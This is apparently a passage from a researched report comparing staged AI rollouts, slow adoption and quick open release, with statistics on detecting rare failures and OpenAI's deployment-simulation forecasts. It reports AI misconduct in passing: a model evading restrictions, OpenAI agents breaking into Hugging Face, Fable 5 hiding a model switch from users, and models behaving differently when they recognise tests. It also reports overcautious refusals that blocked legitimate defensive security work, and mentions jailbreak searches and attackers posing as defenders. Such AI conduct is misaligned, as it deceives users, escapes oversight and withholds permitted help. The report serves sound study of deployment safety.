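OpenAI responded with a broader scheme, *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards before moving to the next stage. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how the protection changes from stage to stage.

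In the research stage, the model trains and works in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet connection. OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring at this stage because it does not think it can yet depend on a model's training to prevent harm. In the internal stage, employees use the model for ordinary work, and the model has access to the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk because the model's actions now directly affect the systems the company uses to build its products. Before this stage, OpenAI tests the model's behaviour, partly by replaying records of earlier programming sessions, and checks how easily it can monitor the model.

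External deployment exposes the model to many more kinds of users and tasks, and some of those users try to make it do harm. OpenAI tests the model again before release, reviews the warnings from internal use and publishes the results. Once the model is public, OpenAI looks for patterns of misuse across many accounts that nobody could see in a single conversation. It also reserves some abilities in cybersecurity and biology for vetted users.

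The weak point is that the decisions rest mostly with OpenAI itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine them, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In an earlier account of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the advisory group advised the company's leadership on whether a model was safe enough to deploy. Altman wrote in 2023 that efforts like his should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, but in the November scheme outside testers examine only the most capable models. OpenAI accepts that its new precautions will slow its releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also wants a much earlier checkpoint, during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should have to document their safety case before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning, the stage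 of training in which a model improves by trial and error.

### Which lessons the developers claim

The developers' best-supported claim is that releasing in steps helps them find faults. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can put a model in every possible situation, and that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In one study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what one might expect. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests could help to rank them. But a developer needed observations from real use to learn how often each model would ignore a warning.

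The developers say much less about delayed harm. Altman expected society to face large questions about bias and lost jobs, and a gradual transition would leave time to notice them. But neither his essay nor the 2025 statement specifies how long a company should watch one system, or wait for users to gain skill and institutions to adapt, before it releases a stronger one. Both texts promise people time and experience without measuring whether people used them.

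GPT-2's staged release offers some evidence on how institutions respond, though only within AI research. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted similar staged releases, and the Partnership on AI, an association of AI companies and other groups, started a project on when to publish models. OpenAI also tried to pass its lessons directly to other developers, but found these conversations difficult because they required people to speak candidly about proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to contact.

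## The case that a staged rollout cannot stand in for slow adoption

Most sceptics accept that a small group of users can find faults. They doubt that it can reveal what takes longer to learn, because a company controls the dates of its rollout but not how quickly harm appears or laws change. Few of the writers whose work supports this case oppose staged rollouts, and some recommend them, but they expect less from them than the engineers and developers do.

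### More users and more time

More users can make up for less time with some harms but not with others. Suppose a fault strikes one user in a million each month, however long that person has used the product. A company watching a thousand users would wait about 83 years, on average, to see one case, while one watching a million would wait about a month.

Suppose a product harms people only after three years of use, perhaps because they slowly lose a skill. A million people who use it for a month have about 83,000 years of use between them, but none of them has used it long enough to be harmed, and the same would be true of ten million people.

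Ibo van de Poel (2015) notes in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that engineers know a great deal about nuclear reactors after running them for more than fifty years, but have very little experience of storing waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years. A writer on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) asks why nobody insisted on more scrutiny before Steve Jobs launched the iPhone, even though the public would have demanded a decade of trials for a revolutionary cancer drug. The comparison is a little unfair, because researchers who test a drug usually have some idea which effects to look for.

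A company can keep watching for problems after general availability, and if it hosts the product it can still fix them in the third year. But by then the harm may have reached millions of people. When the Danes learned about runaway rotors, they had only a couple of dozen turbines to fix.

But slow spread doesn't guarantee that anybody acts. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that society took decades to adopt measures against smoking after people widely understood its effects. To make their case, the sceptics would have to name a harm of AI that takes longer to appear than a limited stage lasts, and show that people would have acted on it in time if the product had spread more slowly. The second is harder to show, and the history of smoking counts against it.

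### Institutions and the adaptation buffer

Rules and habits can reduce the damage a technology does even when its use does not fall. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation. In Britain, for example, pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns. A staged rollout instead changes who has the technology and when. It can give society time to adapt, but others have to make the rules and change the habits.

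Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, compare possible responses, then carry one out and measure whether it works. A company running a limited preview can help with the first step by reporting what it sees. It has much less influence over the last step, which may need money, skilled officials, public understanding and agreement between countries. Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI will cause problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some damage will be hard to reverse. For instance, if many people lose their jobs at once, the resulting unrest may be harder to deal with than the first stages of automation would have been. They still recommend staged rollouts because the extra time helps.

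In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, calls the time available to prepare for a dangerous AI ability an adaptation buffer. For an ability such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, the buffer starts when people can see that the best models will soon have it and ends when models with that ability are widely available. The buffer is limited because an ability gets cheaper to reproduce once somebody has achieved it. By one estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite, training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

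She wants governments and companies to use that time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the newest models into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. She suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a capability, or researchers could lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier.

One company's staged rollout adds little time to prepare for a new AI capability, because that time ends when any developer makes a similar model freely available. Other groups copied GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it. Forecasting looks more promising because preparation can begin before there is a product to roll out. Toner thought tests of whether models help novices make biological weapons had already given enough warning for known pathogens. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H,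 invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding software weaknesses.

This weakens the sceptics' argument somewhat. Under slow adoption, institutions often waited for a technology to arrive before they responded, as the Danish utilities did with wind turbines. A good forecast could give them a head start. But Toner thinks our chances are poor if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She has less hope that adaptation will help if AI systems escape human control.

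### New models before old lessons

When new models arrive every few months, users and institutions have trouble telling which one caused a problem, just as two canaries running at once can spoil each other's results. If a school finds after two years that its pupils write worse than they used to, the pupils may have used several models by then, and the school can't easily tell whether one of them, all of them or something else caused the decline. A rule it wrote to deal with the first model's mistakes may also be out of date.

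Individual users also once had more time between steps in adopting a technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, describe the change in a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. In the 1990s, computers were expensive, so many people tried the internet at work or at a friend's house before they bought one. Connections were slow and there were few websites, and users gained skill as both improved. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this buffer has gone. Developers now give everybody a new AI capability at once, so people have to keep deciding whether to use it.

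They also report that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 introduced a switch that chose the model automatically. The company had begun to choose for its users, most of whom had not learned when to ask for a thinking model. A provider that can change a default can therefore end slow adoption at any time.

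The developers answer that successive models resemble one another, so lessons carry over. Some clearly do, as a lawyer who has caught one chatbot inventing court cases will probably check the next one's citations too. To make their case, the sceptics would have to find lessons that went out of date before people could use them, and the developers would have to show that habits and rules formed around one model still protect people from the next.

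### Technology as a social experiment

The arguments about time concern what people learn, but van de Poel also asks what a company owes the people it learns from. He starts with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know its effects, and by the time they know the effects, it may be too entrenched to change. Van de Poel would rather introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust than try to predict the effects better, as many scholars do. He regards this as an experiment on society, so he asks what would make it acceptable.

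An engineering textbook had already proposed applying the medical rule of informed consent to technology, so that each person affected would be told the risks and asked for permission. Van de Poel finds that this works badly. A company often can't identify everyone a product will affect, and if it could, each person would have a veto, however large the benefit to everybody else. Sometimes the information needed for consent does not exist yet. He therefore turned to four broader principles of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly. After comparing these principles with three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, he drew up sixteen conditions for new technologies.

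Four of them are particularly relevant to staged rollouts. A company might offer a new AI assistant to selected businesses, then to paying subscribers, then to everyone, while running it on its own servers.

The company should contain risks as far as it reasonably can. Hosting the assistant helps, but the company cannot recall what the assistant has already produced. The preview also limits the number of users much better than the number of people affected. If a few hundred selected firms use the assistant to answer customers or sort job applications, they could affect many thousands of people who never signed up.

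Van de Poel asks for conscious scaling up, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more. The launch grows in steps, but it meets the second aim only if the company can use what it learns at one step to change the next. If the company announces the date of general availability before the preview starts, or widens access whenever it has enough servers, it is mainly managing demand. Iterative deployment is a harder case because it may increase only the capability in steps, not the number of people exposed.

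Businesses in a preview know that the product is unfinished, and subscribers may see a warning that it makes mistakes. But users in a canary release or an A/B test often don't know that they are in one, and job applicants may not know that an AI read their letters. The company can't list effects it hasn't discovered, but it could tell people that a trial is under way, what the trial is measuring and what would make the company stop it.

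Some people affected by a staged rollout can't easily withdraw from it. A subscriber can stop using the assistant, and a business can leave the preview, but an employee whose firm has adopted the assistant has less choice, and a job applicant to that firm has none. Someone who doesn't know that a canary release exists can't ask to leave it. Users who want to go back to the previous model may find that the company has retired it.

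On this test, the typical launch does best on gradual scaling and worst on consent, particularly the consent of people who don't use the product. Van de Poel accepts approval by a democratically legitimate body in place of individual consent, but a company that decides alone when to widen a release lacks that approval too.

Developers can fairly reply that slowly adopted technologies often failed the same conditions. Nobody asked pedestrians to consent to cars, for example. A limited preview with a contract and a contact number may treat its participants better than slow adoption did. Van de Poel doesn't intend the conditions as a checklist, and he allows stronger moral reasons to override them. His framework therefore shows that a company can copy the pace of slow adoption and still leave out the people affected, but not that staged rollouts are worse than slow adoption.

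### Is adoption still slow where it matters?

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most serious argument against the sceptics, though they concede that users have lost their buffer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that a company can make software available instantly but people still take a long time to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

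Where mistakes can do serious harm, organisations adopt software more slowly still. The two authors examined about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as their risk of committing a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They think safety is a major reason. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer in the tests. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how much developers could expand driving in each round. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra sums up this argument as two delays: developers must wait for data from real use, and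 people may not want to be guinea pigs.

If this is right, a staged rollout doesn't have to replace slow adoption in medicine or law. General availability starts a second, unplanned stage in which hospitals and firms try the product cautiously and regulators can watch them.

This probably holds for much professional work, but it has limits. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, conceded in May 2026 that an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt anything. People at home don't need an organisation's approval either. Kapoor and Narayanan say that the popularity of AI companions, and the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users, surprised most observers. The sepsis tool also reached hospitals before its weakness came to light, so caution there did not prevent patients from being exposed to the fault.

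The figures are also old. A survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that the share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then. To support their reply, they would need current figures on how many hours people use AI in consequential work, and for which tasks. If those figures were rising quickly, the sceptics' case would be much stronger.

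### What holding back teaches

Developers argue instead that a company learns nothing about real use from a product that nobody uses. The Narayanan and Kapoor essay gives some support to this. Microsoft's Bing chatbot went wrong in long conversations, which its developers had evidently not expected, and Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Another year in the laboratory might not have revealed these problems if nobody had thought of the right test.

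This is a good argument against never releasing a product, but few sceptics ask for that. They want longer stages, or more time between models, and a small stage can include real use. OpenAI watched its own staff use its long-running model and discovered that the model evaded restrictions. To answer the sceptics, a developer would have to show that each wider stage taught it something a longer previous stage would not have. It would also need an example of a stage it extended because users or institutions needed more time, even though the product was working, since delays to fix faults would show only that the rollout finds faults.

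## The case for opening a system to everyone quickly

Supporters of quick release think companies learn things from a wider release that they can't learn from a longer small one, because the public is unlike any group a company would choose. They also think restricting access for a long time does harm, because a few large organisations get the benefits and outsiders can't check the company's claims. They disagree about what opening a system means. OpenAI wants people everywhere to use models that stay on its servers, while advocates of open models want developers to publish the weights so that anyone can run and change a copy.

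### What a varied public finds

Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, collected cases in which ordinary users found harmful behaviour that expert checks had missed. One team had spent many months looking for gender and racial bias in a program that writes captions for images. After release, users complained about many other problems, such as mosques and synagogues being labelled "churches". The team could test only for faults it had thought of, but a user captioning a picture of a synagogue sees the mistake without looking for it.

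Shen and colleagues doubt that hiring more testers solves this, because hired testers work on assigned tasks outside their normal lives and may not resemble the real users. Users can also build on one another's discoveries. When Twitter's automatic cropping tool cut a researcher's Black colleague out of a picture of the two of them, the researcher posted the result, and other users tested the tool on their own pictures. Twitter said it had tested the tool for bias before using it. But the collection includes these cases because users found a fault, so it doesn't show how often the public misses one.

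In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied 35 bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report security flaws. In their model, after a researcher finds a first bug, the chance of finding each further one is a fixed fraction β of the chance of finding the one before. The expected total is 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β). If β were 0.8, each researcher would find about five bugs, so ten researchers would find at most about fifty, however long the company waited. Maillart and colleagues see this limit as support for the idea that each person brings different skills and habits, and so tests the software under slightly different conditions.

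In one study of bug bounty programmes, the number of bugs found rose faster than the number of researchers, though popular programmes may have had more bugs to find. Most discoveries came within weeks of a programme's launch, partly because researchers then moved on to newer programmes. Because bounty hunters are skilled people looking for faults, the study supports inviting a large and varied crowd of experts, which a company could do without opening a product to everyone.

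### Who is left out

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, was too dangerous to release to the public. It gave access to about fifty organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie call it sensible to start with the makers of widely used software, because such models work best on code like the code they learned from. But an attacker who understands medical devices or industrial controls could supply the knowledge the model lacks, and fifty companies don't have enough specialists to defend every field. Schneier and Lie want access for academics and specialists rather than a general release.

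In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026), Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security firm Aisle, accepts that restricting access to AI models with cyber capabilities reduces the number of people able to carry out sophisticated attacks. But she argues that defenders, who are usually short of staff and money, need the same abilities to judge how serious a flaw is and to repair it. She compares the restrictions to the export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which in her view mainly delayed defenders.

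OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Leading American models declined to analyse the data from the attack because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. It had an unusual reason to help, since its own models had done the damage, and a small hospital could not count on the same attention. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports that some security researchers have also moved to open models, some of them Chinese, because the American ones are too restricted. The American companies can no longer see what those researchers do.

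Governments and volunteers have similar complaints about limited access. Prakash (2026) recounts in *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* that India asked for fair access to Mythos to protect its infrastructure. When OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to vetted defenders in the autumn, O'Shei (2026) pointed out in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that big companies depend on open-source projects whose independent maintainers have no corporate security budget.

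The programmes have grown in response to some of this. Glasswing had about 200 members by June, according to SC Media, and Anthropic had promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and up to $100 million in usage credits. Yet Anthropic writes that "millions of organizations and developers" are vulnerable to cyberattacks. Those outside the programme benefit when a member repairs software they use, but they can't use the model on their own code. When an open model catches up, they and the attackers will get it at the same time.

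### How much a restriction protects

Whether this drawback is justified depends on what the restriction prevents. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) called for measuring a model's marginal risk, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what was already possible with closed models or older tools such as web search. They found that past studies of seven kinds of misuse had mostly not measured this.

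Security leaders made a similar argument in a June 2026 open letter, which more than 100 people signed. The US government had just issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that the government was apparently alarmed that Fable could write a "proof of concept", which shows how someone could exploit a flaw. According to the letter, other models could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi 2.7.

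This argument is weaker for a model that is well ahead of the others. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who led the letter, told Axios that only the restricted Mythos models could turn such proofs into fully autonomous attacks. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues cited automatic detection of software flaws as an example of low marginal risk, but warned that the risk would change as models improved. Two years later Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship.

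In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Saxe (2026) would still make such abilities widely available in hosted models. He reasons that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before they release it, while attackers will avoid models whose owners can watch and block them. The last point is doubtful, because CNA reports that attackers have tricked models by posing as defenders. Finding flaws faster helps only if someone fixes them, and maintainers are already struggling with the number of reports they receive.

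Even some critics of restricting access accept doing so briefly. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) concedes that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos. Nathan Lambert has long defended open models, but in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* he calls it "a total blessing" that they reach a new ability 6 to 18 months after closed models.

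### OpenAI's objection to government gating

In June 2026 OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first, at the US government's request. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" and that it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

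OpenAI accepted some limits on access. The same announcement says it chose a phased release partly because its tests could not capture every way people might use the model. Two months earlier, it had offered another model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to the highest tiers of its trusted access programme. OpenAI said then that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", as The Standard's *OpenAI announces restricted-access cybersecurity model* reports. It wanted instead to verify users by more automatic and objective means, and said the programme already included thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

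A rule that anyone can try to meet is fairer than a list of chosen partners. But OpenAI writes the rule and decides who has met it, so a defender it rejects is no better off than one the government leaves out.

### Checking a closed model

Critics also object that outsiders have to take a company's word about a model they can't use. Anthropic, citing 198 cases, reported that Mythos's ratings of how serious flaws were agreed with those of security contractors 89% of the time. Schneier and Lie reply that this figure leaves out how often the model raised false alarms. A model that flags 1,100 pieces of code to find 1,000 faulty ones saves its users a great deal of work, but if it flags 50,000 to find the same 1,000, somebody has to check the other 49,000, and a published list of the real flaws wouldn't show the difference.

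Two writers for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, admitted that they had never used Mythos and had relied on public reports and what partners told them. Once Anthropic released Fable, they tried it themselves and quickly found that its safeguards blocked their security work. Google at first limited its Gemini 4 Argon model to selected cybersecurity workers, and Xataka (2026) complains that only Google published the results.

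Official testers can be left out too. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that the model would be Anthropic's first that the UK's AI Security Institute did not test before release.

These examples make a good case for independent testing, but testing doesn't require giving the whole public access. Schneier and Lie ask for independent audits, published performance figures and funded access for researchers, all of which a company could provide during a limited preview. Opening a hosted model to everyone also doesn't give researchers the weights, which some of them need. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies retire hosted models, which makes experiments impossible to repeat, and that safety filters can block legitimate research, such as simulating how people use toxic speech. To find out where a bias came from,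 researchers also need the training data.

### Correcting a system after release

Quick release is less risky if the company can repair the product quickly. OpenAI says that when someone finds a new way around GPT-5.6's safeguards, its staff reproduce it, judge how serious it is, fix it and add it to the company's regular tests. Each discovery then helps protect every user of the hosted model.

Fable 5 is an example of how quickly a company can correct a problem after launch. The model passed requests on dangerous subjects to an older model and notified the user. It also switched models when a request looked like an attempt to train a smaller model on its answers, but it did not notify the user. Researchers objected that Anthropic was misleading its customers. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June, two days after the launch, according to the Stimson Center.

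### Three assumptions

The case for quick release depends on people noticing harm, the company being able to undo it, and the harm falling on people who accepted the risk.

Users noticed the wrongly labelled synagogues because the mistake was on the screen, but a security flaw may cause no trouble until someone exploits it. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose code anybody can read. Few of the people who use a program are looking for flaws, and those who find one may prefer to keep it secret, which is a reason to doubt the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

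Anthropic could undo the hidden switch in Fable because it ran the model itself. Meta could not do the same with its first Llama model in 2023, because copies of the weights had spread despite its limits on who could have them. But a hosted model can also do permanent damage, for instance if a thief uses it to break into a hospital and steal its records.

The SANS writers who ran into Fable's safeguards had chosen to try it, and they lost little more than some time. People depicted in sexual deepfakes made with open image models had no such choice, and even Lambert, who supports open models, says these image models crossed a red line. In cybersecurity, both open and restricted release can harm people who had no say. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi argues that if anyone with a credit card could use Mythos, attackers would get ways into essentially all the world's software. Schneier and Lie reply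 that if a restricted programme misses a flaw in a hospital's software, patients suffer too. Consent therefore can't settle whether to release such a model, and the decision depends on whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it.

### Who gains from quick release

In the June announcement where it objected to government gating, OpenAI also listed the new models' prices, which run up to $30 per million output tokens (the short pieces of text a model handles). Every week of a limited preview delays most sales of those models. Kapoor and colleagues included employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which had their own reasons to favour open models, although they state in the paper that its views are not necessarily those of their employers. Baloo and Stamos are executives of companies that sell security products.

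Restriction can be profitable too. Prakash thinks the fear around Mythos also served as advertising, and Xataka notes that limited access makes a model harder for competitors to copy. Knowing who profits therefore doesn't settle the argument.

Some parts of the case have more independent support than others. University researchers made the many-users argument before the disputes of 2026, and they had no AI model to sell. Schneier and Lie don't ask for a general release, which would bring in early sales. The claim that companies repair faults quickly relies more on the companies' own accounts, though outsiders could see the change to Fable themselves.

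Fair access, at least, doesn't require general availability. An August 2026 industry letter that OpenAI published asks governments to speed up the expansion of trusted access and to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities capable defensive AI and practical help using it. A company could give these organizations access during a limited preview.

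## What a small group of users can and cannot reveal

How much a small group of users misses in a staged rollout depends first on how rare a failure is and how many times people use the product before the company widens access.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a product fails with the same probability p each time somebody uses it, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that a single use goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n uses in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A company that has seen n uses and no failures can ask how high p could be before such a clean run becomes hard to believe. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%:

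(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If a company sees no failures in n uses, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. By this rule of three, 300 uses without a failure put the limit at about one in 100. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit at 95% confidence as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For ten uses the exact limit is 26% and the rule gives 30%, but by a hundred uses the two are almost the same.

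Medical researchers have written about the rule since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug regulators rely on the same reasoning. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline for drugs intended for long-term use, accepts 100 patients treated for a full year as part of the evidence. If none of them has a serious side effect, the true rate over a year is probably no more than 3%. About 1,500 people take such a drug before approval. Under the guideline, the trials aren't expected to describe side effects rarer than one in 1,000, because a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000 has a 22% chance of not appearing in any of the 1,500.

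### One failure in a million conversations

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. A preview of 100,000 conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one such answer. The company would need about 3 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If the chatbot later held a billion conversations a day, it would give about a thousand dangerous answers daily.

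A preview with 1,000 users, each holding ten conversations a day, takes 300 days to reach 3 million conversations. With a million users it takes about seven hours. For rare faults that strike at random, then, the supporters of quick release are right that no sensible extension of a small preview can make up for a larger crowd. (The same arithmetic sets the number of miles a self-driving car must cover before its maker can show that it is safe.)

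Common faults, however, show up quickly in a small group. If the dangerous answer came once in 1,000 conversations, the same 1,000 users would very probably produce one within a few hours. This is why canary releases work well for catching crashes and failed requests.

These figures are optimistic, because they assume that somebody recognises every failure. If reviewers notice only half of the dangerous answers, the company needs 6 million conversations instead of 3 million. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long before believing a report that there was none. The figures also assume that the conversations are independent. A person tends to ask a chatbot similar things from one day to the next, so 3 million conversations with 1,000 people probably cover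 less ground than 3 million conversations with 3 million people.

### Getting more from a small sample

A developer can learn more by measuring how likely each request is to cause a failure than by counting failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used the fact that a language model may answer the same question differently each time. A request that the model refuses today might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call the probability of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. A refusal looks the same whether this probability is zero or one in 10,000, but measuring it distinguishes the two.

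Even a rare harmful answer becomes likely when enough people send requests. If 100,000 people each send a request with a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, there is about a 63% chance that at least one person will get a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a sample rises in a regular way as the sample grows. They turn each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier requests. For the riskiest requests, the score plotted against the logarithm of the sample size falls close to a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extend it to a much larger sample.

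To test this, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability of a harmful response to any of 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low matter most because they make a model look safer than it is. To save computing, the researchers mostly measured how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is only a proxy for useful instructions.

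The method assumes that requests in the test come from the same source as requests after release. Jones and colleagues note that beta test data would help meet this assumption but would not account for changes over time. Their simulated attackers also don't learn from failed attempts, and a larger sample would not fix either problem.

### What a larger sample does not fix

The rule of three applies only to people like those in the sample who use the product in the same way and for as long. A company can therefore miss four kinds of problem no matter how many conversations it collects.

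Drug regulators have thought most about delayed harm. According to the guideline, most side effects first appear within a few months, but some serious ones may appear only after six, so regulators want some patients to take the drug for a year. Because that is slow and expensive, they accept 100 patients. A side effect that begins in the tenth month and affects one patient in 50 would still have a 13% chance of not appearing in any of the 100. If regulators have a reason to suspect late harm, such as results in animals or experience with a related drug, they want more patients or a longer trial. AI developers have no comparable rule that ties the length of a preview to how long people will use the product.

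Early users may also be unrepresentative. Imagine that one conversation in 1,000 comes from somebody in a mental health crisis, and that the model gives one in 1,000 of those people a dangerous reply. The overall rate is one in a million. If the company invites only software firms to its preview, it may see no such conversations, and even ten million faultless sessions about code would not reveal the danger. Cloudflare had a milder version of this problem when a change that caused trouble for its paying customers caused none for its free ones. The period of the preview can be unrepresentative too. OpenAI's researchers found that the rates of many kinds of bad behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI had also adjusted its instructions to the models during that time.

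Attackers also make estimates from a small group unreliable, because they don't choose their requests at random. A determined attacker may quickly find a request that would come up by accident once in a billion conversations, and once he publishes it, thousands of people can send it the same afternoon. Companies screen the members of a limited preview and know their names, so members have good reasons not to attack the system. An attacker who gets into the preview anyway may save his discovery until everybody has access.

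Companies therefore hire people to attack their models, and they also use computers to do it. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's A100 chips to search for "universal jailbreaks", tricks that get around a model's safeguards on many subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that the automated search will continue for as long as the model is in use. This is sensible, but it also means the company doesn't expect to have found everything before release.

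Finally, some effects appear only when many people use a product. Suppose a navigation app finds a side street that avoids a traffic jam. In a trial with 1% of drivers, those drivers get home ten minutes earlier and nobody else notices. When every driver has the app, the side street jams as well, and its residents can't get out. The trial would have looked like a clear success, because the drivers in it saved time only because the others stayed on the main road.

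The first job applicants to use a writing assistant may get more interviews, but if all applicants use one, employers receive hundreds of polished letters and may stop reading them. Adding more randomly chosen users to a trial won't reveal this until they make up a large share of the people competing with one another. A regional launch can reveal more. For example, a company that opens a navigation app to a whole town can see whether side streets fill up, though one town can't show what would happen in a national market.

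### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has developed a way to learn about an unreleased model's ordinary behaviour without any new users, which *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls deployment simulation. A program takes recent conversations between people and an older model, removes account details and identifying information, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then writes its own reply to that message.

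Another AI model, following fixed instructions, labels the replies that show particular kinds of bad behaviour. If 20 replies in 100,000 contain threats, the researchers predict about the same rate after release. Once the model is public, they apply the same instructions to real conversations to check the prediction. Few safety tests produce a forecast that can be checked later.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour: 11 kinds of forbidden content, such as sexual material or encouragement of extremists, and nine forms of dishonesty and similar faults. They made forecasts for only the last three releases because the first had no predecessor in the study. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers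 left out business customers, OpenAI employees, and conversations with attached files.

### How good the forecasts were

For comparison, the researchers used the difficult prompts on which OpenAI already tests its models. These are real messages that made an earlier model misbehave, and they cover only forbidden content. In 13 cases, the rate of one kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

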